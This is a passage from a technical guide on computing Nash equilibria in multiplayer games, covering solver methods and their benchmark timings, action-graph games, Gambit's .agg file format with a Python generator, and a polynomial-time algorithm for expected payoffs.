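The game with nine equilibria shows how a program can discard a cell. Player 3's payoff difference is linear in p when q is fixed and linear in q when p is fixed, so its lowest value in a cell is at a corner. In the cell where p and q are both between 1/2 and 1, it equals 0.5, 3, 3 and 12 at the four corners. Player 3 is therefore never indifferent there, whatever r is, and the program can discard this quarter of the space. If a cell might still contain several solutions, the program splits it again.

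Splitting cannot isolate solutions that form a curve, which is one reason enumpoly limits the work it does on each support.

Since version 16.3.0, users have been able to pass the equations for a payoff table to PHCpack, a separate program by the mathematician Jan Verschelde. PHCpack also uses path-following, but unlike the solvers described earlier, it follows every solution of its starting system, including those that are complex numbers. Most of the resulting solutions cannot be probabilities, so the program filters them out afterwards.

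Sodomaco and Weigert (2026), in *Nash Loci*, describe the same approach in algebraic terms: find all the complex solutions first, then keep those with positive probabilities. For almost every game of a given size, the number of complex solutions is the same, and their formula gives the following totals when all three players mix all their strategies:

| Strategies per player | Complex solutions |
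|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 56 |
| 5 | 346 |

Each of these figures is for one support. A three-player game with five strategies per player has 31³ = 29,791 supports, so even a program that solves each system quickly may take a long time to finish.

### Mixed-integer programs

A mixed-integer program replaces the list of supports with an on/off switch for each strategy. Let v be player i's best expected payoff, s the amount by which strategy a falls short of it, and R the difference between player i's highest and lowest payoffs in the table. If z is the switch for strategy a, the constraints are

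- s = v − uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ), with s ≥ 0
- σᵢ(a) ≤ z
- s ≤ (1 − z) × R
- z is 0 or 1.

The shortfall must be zero if the switch is on, and the probability must be zero if it is off. Together these constraints are equivalent to the best-response condition.

With two players, everything except the switches is linear. The solver first allows the switches to take fractional values, which leaves an ordinary linear program, and then tries 0 and 1 for one switch at a time. A 10×10 game has 20 switches. If the linear program has no solution once 5 of them are fixed, the solver can discard all 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings of the other 15 at once.

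Tuomas Sandholm, Andrew Gilpin and Vincent Conitzer introduced this method for two-player games in 2005. It can also find a particular equilibrium, such as the one with the highest total payoff. The three equilibria of the 3×2 game have total payoffs of 6, 5.8 and about 6.67, so the solver would return the one where player 1 mixes rows 2 and 3.

On GAMUT's games, the mixed-integer solver was faster than Lemke–Howson but slower than support search. Sandholm and colleagues then generated games whose equilibria all had medium-sized supports. On these games their solver was much faster than support search, but it no longer beat Lemke–Howson. Support search is slow on such games because there are so many medium-sized supports to try. When each player has 300 strategies, there are 90,000 pairs of pure strategies but about 10¹⁷⁸ pairs of supports with 150 strategies each.

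### The exclusion method

Berg and Sandholm (2017), in *Exclusion Method for Finding Nash Equilibrium in Multiplayer Games*, search the space of probabilities without guessing supports. The program divides the space into boxes and calculates the players' regret at the centre of each. Regret changes only gradually as the probabilities change, so if it is high at the centre of a small box, no point in the box can have zero regret. The program proceeds as follows:

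1. Choose a promising box, meaning a large one with low regret at its centre.
2. Stop if the regret at the centre is at most ε.
3. Discard the box if the regret is too high for the box to contain an equilibrium.
4. Otherwise, cut the box in half along its longest side and return to step 1.

Step 3 discards a box if some player's regret at its centre is more than M times the distance from the centre to a corner, where M is twice the difference between that player's highest and lowest payoffs.

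The rule as published can wrongly exclude an equilibrium, because M limits the effect of changing one probability, while several probabilities can change at once. Suppose player 1's first strategy gives a payoff of 1 if players 2 and 3 both choose their own first strategies and 0 otherwise, and player 1's second strategy gives 0 if they both do and 1 otherwise. Players 2 and 3 always get 0. If player 1 plays the second strategy and the others each choose their first with probability 0.85, player 1's regret is 0.445. M is 2, so the rule excludes every equilibrium within a distance of 0.22. But if both probabilities fall to 0.7, a distance of 0.21, player 1 has no regret and the profile is an equilibrium. Multiplying M by the square root of the number of probabilities corrects the rule but makes the boxes smaller. The answers in the experiments are still sound, because the program checks the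 regret of each answer before it stops.

Berg and Sandholm tested the method on 1,000 random games of each size, with payoffs between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.001 and a limit of 900 seconds per game:

| Players | Strategies each | Average seconds | Median seconds | Games over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 26 | 1.2 | 1% |
| 3 | 5 | 900 | 900 | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 352 | 87 | 30% |
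| 5 | 3 | 520 | 589 | 46% |

They also ran it without a time limit on three-player, three-strategy games from GAMUT, and it solved every game. The next table shows its average times in seconds and those of three solvers from Gambit 15.0, along with the percentage of games that each Gambit solver failed to solve.

| Kind of game | Exclusion | logit | gnm | enumpoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | 2.8 | 0.06 (0.3%) | 0.24 (0.1%) | 3.3 (50%) |
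| Congestion | 29 | 0.05 (0%) | 0.05 (0.2%) | 0.05 (0.6%) |
| Covariant | 95 | 0.05 (1%) | 0.13 (3%) | 36 (0%) |
| Polymatrix | 172 | 0.05 (0.4%) | 0.06 (1%) | 0.04 (50%) |
| Random graphical | 35,000 | 0.06 (0.3%) | 0.08 (3%) | 6.3 (6%) |

Gambit's logit solver was hundreds of thousands of times faster than the exclusion method on random graphical games, but it failed on about one in 300 of them. Berg and Sandholm therefore suggest running a fast solver first and using the exclusion method only if that fails. On some of the polymatrix games, every Gambit solver they tried failed, so the exclusion method is useful as a fallback, at least for games this small.

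The tests also covered a simpler complete method, which checks every profile whose probabilities are multiples of 1/k. For three players with three strategies each, k = 18 gives 6,859,000 profiles, and checking them took about 15 minutes. The theoretical guarantee of an ε of 0.001 requires a k of about 19 million, which gives 5.7 × 10⁴² profiles.

### Quadratic programs for game trees

*Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) extends the sequence form's complementarity conditions to three or more players. These conditions require each sequence's weight times its slack to be zero. With three players, a sequence's expected payoff also contains products of two opponents' weights, so every nonlinear term is a product of two unknowns, which the commercial optimiser Gurobi can handle directly. With four players,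 the payoff contains products of three weights. The program defines an extra variable for the product of two of them, which reduces each such term to a product of two unknowns.

The main test was three-player Kuhn poker, which adds an ace to the two-player deck and has a full game tree of 601 nodes. Ganzfried also used a 415-node version that leaves out clearly bad moves, such as folding an ace.

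| Game | Quadratic program | Gambit's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced | 2.47 seconds | 43 seconds |
| Full | no solution after 24 hours | 2 minutes 34 seconds |

Some of Gambit's other multiplayer solvers crashed on the reduced game, and Ganzfried stopped the rest after ten minutes without a solution. Gurobi solved the game in a few seconds when dominated moves were removed beforehand. It found no solution to the full game, although the quadratic program for that game had only about twice as many products.

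Ganzfried calls the method exact in the sense that it is meant to solve the equilibrium conditions themselves, not an approximation of them. Its answers are not exact fractions, as those of Gambit's lcp are. Gurobi accepts a solution if it violates each constraint by no more than a set tolerance, 10⁻⁶ by default. A strategy with a probability of 0.001 can therefore pass even if it earns 0.001 less than the best one, although the product of these two numbers should be zero.

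In the reduced game, no player could gain more than 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ by deviating from the answer. This is about the size of a rounding error and well below the tolerance. For the logit answer, the largest gain was 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, some of which may come from Gambit's graphical interface, which showed the probabilities to only four significant digits.

The quadratic program also works on payoff tables. Ganzfried compared it with an earlier mixed-integer program on 1,000 random games of each size. With three players and six strategies each, the quadratic program took 7.0 seconds on average and the mixed-integer program 18.9. With four players and three strategies each, the averages were 0.33 and 1.56 seconds. The mixed-integer program was slower even though its tolerance was 100 times looser. Ganzfried notes that newer methods are faster than both on payoff tables.

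### Spatial branch-and-bound

One of these newer methods comes from Černý, Das Gupta and Kroer (2025), in *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium*. It does without switches and minimises a single number w, subject to two conditions for every strategy a of every player i:

- v ≥ uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ)
- σᵢ(a) × (v − uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ)) ≤ w.

At an equilibrium, w is zero. If the solver stops early, w still limits how large each player's regret can be. A player's regret is at most the sum of these products, so it can't exceed w times the player's number of strategies. For a player with five strategies, a w of 10⁻⁶ means a regret of at most 5 × 10⁻⁶.

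The difficulty is that the conditions multiply probabilities together. Branch-and-bound replaces each product with straight-line limits that are easy to compute with. If two probabilities x and y can each be anything from 0 to 1, the limits are

- xy ≥ 0 and xy ≥ x + y − 1
- xy ≤ x and xy ≤ y.

At x = y = 1/2, these limits allow the product to take any value from 0 to 0.5, although its true value is 0.25. If the solver halves the ranges, the widest gap between the limits falls from 0.5 to 0.125. It keeps dividing until the limits are tight enough. It discards any region where the limits force w to be higher than in the best solution so far.

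A good early solution saves a lot of computation. The program first runs KNITRO, a fast optimiser that may find only a locally best solution, and gives the result to Gurobi as a starting point. A mixed-integer program that looks for any equilibrium cannot use such a starting point, because it has no way to rank incomplete solutions.

Černý and colleagues ran spatial branch-and-bound on 96 random graphical games with up to six players and six strategies each, with a limit of one hour. It found an equilibrium in all 96. Gurobi with the mixed-integer formulation ran out of time on 77, and a 2023 method by Youzhi Zhang and colleagues ran out of time on 76. When these two methods finished, the regret was typically between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, about the limit of Gurobi's precision. Spatial branch-and-bound was sometimes several orders of magnitude more precise.

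ADIDAS, an approximate gradient-based method in OpenSpiel, also solved all 96 games, but it does not guarantee convergence to an exact equilibrium. On small games, spatial branch-and-bound, if stopped early, reached the same regret sooner than ADIDAS. On the largest games, the two took about the same time.

The tests left out Gambit's solvers because earlier experiments had shown that the two mixed-integer baselines were faster. Testing logit on these 96 games would still be useful, since it was the most reliable fast solver in Berg and Sandholm's tests. The method still needs the whole payoff table, which Černý and colleagues see as the main obstacle to larger games.

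### How far random games predict structured ones

Random games are a poor test of a solver. As the number of strategies grows, the chance that a random game has a pure equilibrium approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, and a program can find such an equilibrium just by checking the payoff table. Random two-player games also usually have an equilibrium where each player mixes only two strategies, so a solver that does well on them may only be good at finding equilibria with small supports.

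GAMUT only partly solves this problem, because its generators still fill in many payoffs at random. Černý and colleagues tested five kinds of GAMUT game with up to six players and six strategies each. A simple search through the pure profiles took less than two seconds per game, and only random graphical games consistently had no pure equilibrium. They therefore used only those games in their main test, so its results provide little evidence of how the method would perform on other kinds.

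The same change to a solver can also have different effects on different games. Sandholm and colleagues had found that making a solver look for the equilibrium with the highest total payoff or the smallest support could speed up the search. When Černý and colleagues tried this, it helped on random games but had no consistent effect on the graphical games.

Porter and colleagues kept the size of the game fixed and varied only the correlation between the players' payoffs. At a correlation of 1 all players want the same outcome, and in a two-player game −1 makes their interests directly opposed. Independent random payoffs have a correlation of 0. With two players and 300 strategies each, support search was fast above 0 and became much slower between 0 and −0.3. At −0.9, neither support search nor Lemke–Howson solved any game within the time limit.

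With six players and five strategies each, the lowest possible correlation is −0.2. Support search slowed sharply between 0 and −0.1, and simplicial subdivision began to slow at about 0.4. The global Newton method's running time hardly changed. Testing only at a correlation of 0 would not have shown most of these differences.

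## Action-graph games and the .agg file, from 2004

None of the multiplayer games in these tests had more than six players, and a solver that reads the full payoff table cannot handle many more. Action-graph games can express any game, and they describe many larger games without the full table. Navin Bhat and Kevin Leyton-Brown introduced them in 2004, building on a narrower model that Leyton-Brown and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2003. The 2011 paper by Jiang and colleagues gives the full definition and two extensions, function nodes and additive payoffs.

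### Players, action nodes and configurations

The nodes of an action graph represent actions, rather than players as in a graphical game. Each player places one token on a node, and all players do so simultaneously. A player's payoff depends on the node they chose and on the number of tokens on each node that has an edge to the chosen node.

An action-graph game consists of

- n players
- a set of actions Aᵢ for each player i, which may overlap with other players' sets
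- a directed graph with one node for each distinct action
- a payoff function uᵅ for each action α.

The neighbourhood of α, written ν(α), is the set of nodes with an edge to α. It can include α itself. A configuration lists the number of players on each node, and uᵅ assigns a payoff to every possible list of counts for the nodes in ν(α).

Payoffs are anonymous because uᵅ takes only counts as input. Missing edges express context-specific independence, meaning that the payoff from choosing α does not depend on how many players choose any action outside ν(α).

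Jiang and colleagues give the example of vendors choosing among four locations along a beach. Some sell ice cream, some sell strawberries, and a third group can sell either but only on the west side. The graph has eight nodes, one for each product at each location. Vendors of both products at locations 1 and 2 affect an ice cream vendor at location 1, so the node for ice cream at location 1 has four neighbours. The graph does not change with the number of vendors.

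### Ten sites in a row

Suppose ten players each choose one of ten sites in a row, and each player's payoff depends on how many players are at their site and at the sites next to it.

Take a player at site 4. Each of the other nine players is at site 3, site 4, site 5 or somewhere else. The number of ways to divide nine players among four groups is C(12, 3) = 220, so site 4 needs 220 payoffs. A site at the end of the row has only one site beside it, which leaves three groups and C(11, 2) = 55 payoffs. The whole game needs

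8 × 220 + 2 × 55 = 1,870 payoffs.

For each of a player's ten choices of site, the symmetric encoding stores a payoff for every way the other nine players can spread over the ten sites, for a total of 10 × C(18, 9) = 486,200 payoffs. The normal form stores 10 × 10¹⁰ = 10¹¹.

A graphical game also needs 10¹¹ payoffs here. Any two players might choose neighbouring sites, so every player is linked to every other.

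The differences grow with the number of players:

| Players | Action graph | Symmetric encoding | Normal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,870 | 486,200 | 10¹¹ |
| 20 | 12,740 | 69,069,000 | 2 × 10²¹ |
| 100 | 1,383,700 | about 3.9 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁰² |

### A bound on the number of payoffs

The same counting argument works for any action graph. Let I be the largest number of neighbours that any node has. Once one player has chosen α, the other n − 1 players fall into at most I + 1 groups, one for each neighbour and one for everywhere else. There are C(n − 1 + I, I) ways to divide them, so a game with |A| distinct actions needs at most

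|A| × C(n − 1 + I, I) payoffs.

For the ten sites, I is 3 and the bound is 10 × 220 = 2,200. The true figure is lower because the end sites have fewer neighbours. If I stays fixed, the bound grows no faster than nᴵ, which is polynomial in the number of players.

Nodes can also represent things other than places. In another example from Jiang and colleagues, people choose a field of study and a level of education, and their pay depends on how many others make the same or a similar choice. There are three fields with four levels each, plus the option of stopping after high school, which makes 13 actions. No action has more than five neighbours. With 20 players, the bound is 13 × C(24, 5) = 552,552 payoffs, while the symmetric encoding needs about 1.8 billion.

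### Why any game fits

An action graph can represent any payoff table if each player has a separate set of nodes and every node has incoming edges from all the other players' nodes. Each count is then 0 or 1, and together the counts show exactly what everyone else chose.

The 3×2 game from the earlier sections becomes a graph with five nodes. Each of the three row nodes has the two column nodes as neighbours and stores two payoffs. Each of the two column nodes has the three row nodes as neighbours and stores three payoffs. The graph therefore stores 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 payoffs, the same number as the normal form.

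An action graph never stores more payoffs than the normal form of the same game. Each payoff stored at a node α belongs to a list of counts that arises from at least one strategy profile in which some player i chooses α. The stored payoff can therefore be matched with player i's entry for that profile in the normal form. No two stored payoffs share an entry, because the profile and the player determine both α and the counts.

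The graph also takes up space. For the 3×2 game, the neighbour lists contain 12 node numbers, as many as there are payoffs, so an action graph is a poor choice for a small game without structure. In larger games, the payoffs soon outnumber the edges.

### Function nodes and the Coffee Shop game

A player may care about every other location but only in a summarised way. In the Coffee Shop game, each player opens a shop on one block of a city grid or stays out of the market. A shop's payoff depends on three numbers:

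- the shops on the same block
- the shops on the surrounding blocks
- the shops anywhere else.

In some of their experiments, Jiang and colleagues set a shop's payoff to 20 minus the square of the number of shops on its block, minus the number on the surrounding blocks, minus the logarithm of one more than the number elsewhere. With two shops on a block, three around it and none elsewhere, each shop on the block earns 20 − 4 − 3 − 0 = 13.

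A basic action graph is an inefficient way to store this game. Shops on every block affect every other block, so each of the 25 blocks in a 5×5 grid has 25 neighbours. With 80 players, the graph needs 25 × C(104, 25) payoffs, or about 1.9 × 10²⁵. Most of them are duplicates, because very different arrangements of shops give the same three numbers.

A function node is an extra node that no player can choose. Its value is a function of its neighbours' counts, usually their sum. For each block, the Coffee Shop game needs one function node to add up the shops on the surrounding blocks and another to add up those further away. The block's three neighbours are then itself and the two function nodes. The other 79 players fall into four groups, those on the same block, on the surrounding blocks, further away and out of the market, so each block needs C(82, 3) = 88,560 payoffs. The 25 blocks together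 need 2,214,000, while the normal form would need more than 1.2 × 10¹¹⁵.

Function nodes also let players have different payoffs for the same action, which a shared action node does not allow. In the 20-person vote from the section on .nfg files, each voter gets separate action nodes for yes and no, and one function node counts the yes votes. Each of the 40 action nodes stores a payoff for 20 possible counts, for a total of 800 payoffs, the same number as in the anonymous encoding.

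### Additive payoffs

Even with function nodes, the number of payoffs grows quickly if an action has many neighbours. An additive payoff function avoids this by storing one weight per neighbour and computing the payoff as

uᵅ = Σ λₘ · c(m), summing over the neighbours m of α,

where c(m) is the count or value at m and λₘ is its weight.

The payoffs that Jiang and colleagues use for the beach vendors have this form. Let I₁ and I₂ be the numbers of ice cream vendors at locations 1 and 2, and S₁ and S₂ the numbers of strawberry vendors. An ice cream vendor at location 1 earns

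−I₁ − 0.6 I₂ + 0.8 S₁ + 0.48 S₂.

The four nodes at the ends of the beach need four weights each, and the other four need six each, so 40 weights describe the game for any number of vendors.

Weighted sums of function nodes can also encode congestion games. Suppose driver A can take road 1 alone or roads 1 and 2, and driver B can take roads 2 and 3 or road 3 alone. Each road gets two function nodes, one that counts the drivers on it and one that converts that count into a cost. Each action has the cost nodes of its roads as neighbours, each with a weight of −1. If A takes roads 1 and 2 while B takes roads 2 and 3, A's total cost is the cost of road 1 with one driver plus the cost of road 2 with two. The encoding is about as large as the original congestion game.

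For a polymatrix game, a function node holds a player's payoff from the two-player game against one opponent, and the payoff of each action is the sum of the nodes for all opponents, each with a weight of 1.

Some games are compact only in this combined form. Suppose each driver also gets a reward that depends on the whole route and isn't a sum of rewards for separate roads. Jiang and colleagues point out that an equivalent congestion game exists, but that the standard construction requires exponentially many facilities. The action graph requires only one extra function node per driver.

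### The eight parts of an .agg file

Gambit reads action-graph games from text files with the extension .agg. This is a complete file for the coordination game from the section on path-following, in which two players each earn 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise:

```
#AGG
# 1. Number of players
2
# 2. Number of action nodes
2
# 3. Number of function nodes
0
# 4. Number of actions for each player
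2 2
# 5. Each player's actions
0 1
0 1
# 6. Number of neighbours of each node, then the neighbours
1 0
1 1
# 7. Type of each function node (none here)
# 8. Payoffs for each action node
0 0 2
0 0 1
```

Numbering starts at 0, so node 0 is A and node 1 is B. Each player can choose either node. In part 6, `1 0` means that node 0 has one neighbour, node 0 itself. A player who chooses A needs to know only how many players chose A, because with two players that also shows how many chose B.

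In part 8, the first number on each line is the type of the payoff list. According to the Gambit Project's *The action graph game (.agg) file format*, type 0 is a plain list of payoffs for all possible counts, in order. On the first line, the payoffs are 0 if one player chose A and 2 if both did. The file therefore stores four payoffs instead of the normal form's eight.

Type 1 writes out the counts beside each payoff:

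```
1 2
[1] 0
[2] 2
```

The first line gives the type and the number of entries. Type 1 takes more space but is easier to check, because the order of a type 0 list can be surprising. In the 3×2 game, the neighbours of row 1 are column 1 and column 2. The possible counts are [0 1], which means that player 2 chose column 2, and [1 0], which means column 1. In lexicographic order [0 1] comes first, so the payoffs for column 2 come before those for column 1:

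| Node | Payoff line |
|---|---|
| Row 1 | `0 3 3` |
| Row 2 | `0 5 2` |
| Row 3 | `0 6 0` |
| Column 1 | `0 3 2 3` |
| Column 2 | `0 1 6 2` |

Someone who copied row 2 from the printed table would write `0 2 5`. The file would still be valid but would describe a different game. The same kind of mistake is easy to make in an .nfg file.

The original format did not include the first line, `#AGG`. In May 2013, Jiang and colleagues asked users to add it so that Gambit would recognise the files. Lines that start with # are comments. The format has no place for a title or for the names of players and actions, but comments can record what each node means.

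### Writing a larger file

The file for the ten sites is too long to type but easy to generate. This Python program uses the Coffee Shop payoff without its last term, so a player earns 20 minus the square of the number at the same site, minus the number at the sites beside it:

```
from itertools import product

n = sites = 10
near = [[t for t in (s - 1, s, s + 1) if 0 <= t < sites]
        for s in range(sites)]

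lines = ["#AGG", str(n), str(sites), "0"]
lines.append(" ".join([str(sites)] * n))
lines += [" ".join(map(str, range(sites)))] * n
lines += [" ".join(map(str, [len(v)] + v)) for v in near]

for s, v in enumerate(near):
    own = v.index(s)
    payoffs = [20 - c[own]**2 - (sum(c) - c[own])
               for c in product(range(n + 1), repeat=len(v))
               if c[own] >= 1 and sum(c) <= n]
    lines.append(" ".join(map(str, [0] + payoffs)))

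with open("sites.agg", "w") as f:
    f.write("\n".join(lines) + "\n")
```

The list `near` contains the action graph. The last loop goes through every possible list of counts in lexicographic order and skips those with nobody at the site or more than ten players in total. That leaves 220 payoffs for each inner site and 55 for each end site.

### What the file format leaves out

In theory, a function node can compute anything. The .agg format offers eight types:

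| Type | Value of the function node |
|---|---|
| 0 | the sum of the neighbours' counts |
| 1 | whether any neighbour has a player on it |
| 2 | the highest-numbered neighbour with a player on it |
| 3 | the lowest-numbered neighbour with a player on it |
| 10 to 13 | versions of types 0 to 3 with a weight for each action and a default value |

The line `10 0 [2 3 4]`, for example, describes a weighted sum that starts at 0. If two players choose the first action and one chooses the third, the value is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8.

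None of these types can test whether a count has reached a threshold. In the 20-person vote, a function node that indicated only whether the motion had reached 11 votes would reduce the file from 800 payoffs to 80, because each of the 40 action nodes would need one payoff for a pass and one for a failure. With the documented types, the file must store a payoff for every possible number of votes.

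The format also has no additive payoff type, and function nodes can't be neighbours of other function nodes. Congestion games therefore lose some of their compactness unless each action uses a single resource, such as one road. With 100 drivers, a route over three roads may need a payoff for each combination of three counts, or up to a million numbers, while the congestion game stores 300 costs for the same roads.

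Polymatrix games with whole-number payoffs can avoid the limit by using type 10. Each action gets a function node whose weights are that action's payoffs against each opposing action. The weighted sum is the player's total payoff, so the payoff list repeats it. With ten players, five actions each and payoffs from 0 to 10 in every two-player game, each of the 50 actions needs 50 weights and at most 91 payoffs. The total is at most 7,050 numbers, compared with 97,656,250 in the full table.

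### Bayesian games and the .bagg file

In a Bayesian game, each player has private information, called its type, such as whether its costs are low or high. The other players know only the probability of each type. Jiang and Leyton-Brown extended action graphs to these games in 2010.

A .bagg file starts with the line `#BAGG` and has ten parts. It adds the number of types for each player and the probability of each type, and it lists a set of actions for each type instead of each player. This block is for two players with two types each:

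```
0.5 0.5
0.2 0.8
```

The first player is equally likely to have either type, and the second player has their second type with probability 0.8. The file treats players' types as independent, although the theory does not require this. According to *Solving large structured games* (Jiang, 2016), a Bayesian network, a compact description of related probabilities, can represent types that depend on one another.

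Suppose each player in the ten-site game has low or high costs, which affect only that player's own payoff. Each site gets two action nodes, one for each cost level, and a function node that adds up their counts. The file then holds 2 × 1,870 = 3,740 payoffs. A table listing every player's payoff for every combination of cost levels and sites would hold 10 × 2¹⁰ × 10¹⁰, or about 10¹⁴.

Gambit solves such a game by treating each type of each player as a separate agent. An equilibrium among these agents is always an equilibrium among the players, because only one of a player's types moves in any play of the game. This is not always true in game trees.

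### Games over time and choices with many parts

In 2009, Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Avi Pfeffer introduced temporal action-graph games, which extend the encoding to games with several time steps. The example in Jiang's thesis is a tollbooth where cars arrive in groups and each driver picks a lane. The encoding keeps counts for the lanes at each time step, so the size of the description doesn't depend on the number of possible histories.

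Resource graph games address a different problem, in which a single player has too many strategies to list. Jiang gives the example of patrols in a subway system, where a strategy is a schedule of places and times. If a patrol can be at any of five stations in each of ten periods, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible schedules but only 50 combinations of station and period. A resource graph has one node for each combination, and a player chooses several nodes at once. Linear constraints rule out impossible choices, such as two stations in the same period, and the player's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from the chosen nodes.

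In 2016, resource graph games had only a preliminary implementation outside Gambit. Neither resource graphs nor temporal action graphs appear in the Gambit changelog up to version 17.0.0-beta.2.

### Someone has to find the structure

The size of an .agg file depends on the graph its author chooses to represent the game. The same 80-player Coffee Shop game needs 1.9 × 10²⁵ payoffs without function nodes and 2.2 million with them. A program could search a full payoff table for repeated values, but the games that most need a compact encoding have tables too large to write out.

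A small change to the rules can also make the file much larger. If the exact position of every rival in the ten-site game had even a slight effect on payoffs, every site would neighbour every other, and the file would grow from 1,870 payoffs to 486,200. If the number of distant rivals mattered but their positions did not, 1,870 would still be enough, because the counts at nearby sites already determine how many players are further away.

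Jiang and Damien Bargiacchi developed AGGUI, a graphical editor that lets users draw action graphs and see equilibria on them. An extended version of GAMUT generates Coffee Shop games, ice cream games and symmetric games on random graphs. Positronic Economist, a modelling language by David Thompson, builds on action graphs. According to Jiang, researchers have modelled advertising auctions, strategic voting and the allocation of wireless spectrum as action-graph games.

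### What Gambit can read and write

One line of Python loads the ten-site file:

```
g = gbt.read_agg("sites.agg")
```

The function returns an ordinary Gambit game. According to the Gambit Project's *pygambit.gambit.read_agg*, it raises a `ValueError` if the file does not describe a valid game. Before version 16.7, some malformed files crashed the program instead. Version 16.7 also fixed a fault that could crash Gambit on valid action-graph games.

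Since version 17.0.0-alpha.2, released in August 2026, Gambit has read the numbers in .agg files exactly, as it already did for other formats. Version 17 also has a `get_payoffs` function that returns the payoffs for any pure strategy profile in any kind of game. Checking a few profiles this way is a quick test for payoffs in the wrong order.

Gambit's support for .bagg files is less clear. In 2016 Jiang said Gambit could read and solve them, and the Gambit Project still documents the format. However, the project's list of Python functions for version 16.6 includes readers for .gbt, .efg, .nfg and .agg files but none for .bagg.

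Gambit has no documented way to write an .agg file. The version 16.6 manual lists functions that write .efg and .nfg files, and the changelog for version 17 lists none for .agg. A user who loads the ten-site game can save it only as a full table of 10¹¹ payoffs, so the original .agg file, or the program that generated it, is worth keeping.

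## Computing equilibria on an action graph: the algorithm and its timings

The .agg file for the ten-site game stores only 1,870 payoffs, but the ordinary formula for an expected payoff still has one term for each combination of the other nine players' choices, or 10⁹ terms for a single site. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Action-Graph Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2006) gives an algorithm that avoids this by averaging over counts of players at sites instead of combinations of choices.

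### An expected payoff in three steps

Suppose a player at site 4 has three rivals, who choose the same site with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The player earns 20 minus the square of the number of players at the site, and the other sites have no effect. The program works as follows:

1. Merge all the actions that don't affect the chosen one. Every other site becomes a single action, "elsewhere", which the rivals choose with probabilities 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4.
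2. Work out the probability of each possible number of arrivals, adding one rival at a time.
3. Multiply each probability by the payoff for that number of arrivals, and add up the results.

Step 2 produces this table:

| Rivals included | 0 arrivals | 1 arrival | 2 arrivals | 3 arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1/2 | 1/2 | | |
| first and second | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | |
| all three | 6/24 | 11/24 | 6/24 | 1/24 |

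Each row needs only the row above it. For example, exactly one of the three rivals arrives if one of the first two came and the third stays away, or if neither came and the third arrives:

1/2 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 11/24.

The payoffs for 0, 1, 2 and 3 arrivals are 19, 16, 11 and 4, so step 3 gives

(6 × 19 + 11 × 16 + 6 × 11 + 1 × 4) / 24 = 15.

In the full ten-site game, the sites on either side matter too, so each rival has four relevant choices. Merging reduces the 10⁹ combinations to 4⁹ = 262,144, and counting reduces those to 220. The program needs 1,980 multiplications to find their probabilities.

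Step 2 was the main advance on earlier work. Bhat and Leyton-Brown had already merged irrelevant actions in *Computing Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games* (2004), but their general method still went through every remaining combination. Its running time was exponential in the number of players, except in symmetric games.

### Running time

Let n be the number of players and |A| the number of distinct actions. If the chosen action has I neighbours and C possible lists of counts, the running time is proportional to

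n|A| + nI²C.

The first term is the time spent merging. The second is the time spent adding the players, because each of the n rounds handles at most C lists, each list has up to I + 1 continuations, and looking up a list of I counts takes time proportional to I.

C is never larger than the number of payoffs the file stores for the action, so the running time is polynomial in the size of the file. If I stays fixed as the number of players grows, the time grows no faster than nᴵ⁺¹. For the ten sites, this bound is n⁴, so doubling the number of players multiplies the work by about 16. In a game without structure, C is as large as the number of combinations, and the method saves no work.

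The program can also skip every list of counts that has zero probability. This helps when players use only a few of their actions, as they often do in equilibrium. Starting with the players who have the fewest relevant choices also helps, because the early rounds then have fewer lists to handle.

### Function nodes and additive payoffs

The same method works with a function node if the program can update the node's value one player at a time. Suppose a node holds the highest bid in an auction. If the highest bid so far is 5 and the next player bids 7 with probability 0.2, the value rises to 7 with that probability and otherwise depends on the player's other bids. Jiang and colleagues call such nodes "contribution-independent", and all the function types in the .agg format have this property. In the Coffee Shop game, the time to compute one expected payoff grows only in proportion to the number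 of blocks.

More complicated function nodes may take their values from other function nodes. Jiang and colleagues translate the calculation for these nodes into a Bayesian network, on which standard algorithms run in polynomial time if its treewidth is bounded.

Additive payoffs are simpler, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. In the example with three rivals, the expected number of arrivals is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 13/12. If each arrival reduced the player's payoff by 6, the expected reduction would be 6.5, and the program could compute this without the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 arrivals.

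### Repeated entries in the payoff Jacobian

Each entry of the payoff Jacobian is an expected payoff with two players' actions fixed, so a program can calculate every entry with the three-step method. The ten-site game has 10 × 9 × 10 × 10 = 9,000 entries for pairs of different players, but many of them are equal:

- If player 1 is at site 4, it makes no difference whether player 2 is at site 1 or site 9. Player 2's ten choices give only four different entries, for sites 3, 4, 5 and everywhere else. Applying this to every site leaves at most 3,420 different entries.
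- All players have the same payoffs. Player 1's expected payoff at site 4 with player 2 at site 5 is therefore the same as player 2's at site 4 with player 1 at site 5. This halves the number again, to 1,710.

The remaining entries can share much of their calculation. Jiang and Leyton-Brown point out that adding players one at a time is the same as multiplying polynomials:

(1/2 + x/2)(2/3 + x/3)(3/4 + x/4) = (6 + 11x + 6x² + x³) / 24.

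The power of x is the number of arrivals, and its coefficient is the probability of that number. Dividing the result by (3/4 + x/4) removes the third rival and leaves 1/3 + x/2 + x²/6, which is the second row of the table. A program can therefore multiply all the players' polynomials together once and then divide out one player's at a time.

Division does not always work with function nodes. If one player always bids 5 and nobody ever bids more, the highest bid is always 5, which gives no information about the other bids. When division fails, the program splits the players into two halves. To leave out each of eight players in turn, it can combine players 5 to 8 with each group of three from players 1 to 4, then combine players 1 to 4 with each group of three from players 5 to 8. It finds the groups of three by splitting each half again.

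On Coffee Shop games, these shortcuts made the Jacobian about 50 times faster to compute than working out each entry separately.

### Faster steps along the same path

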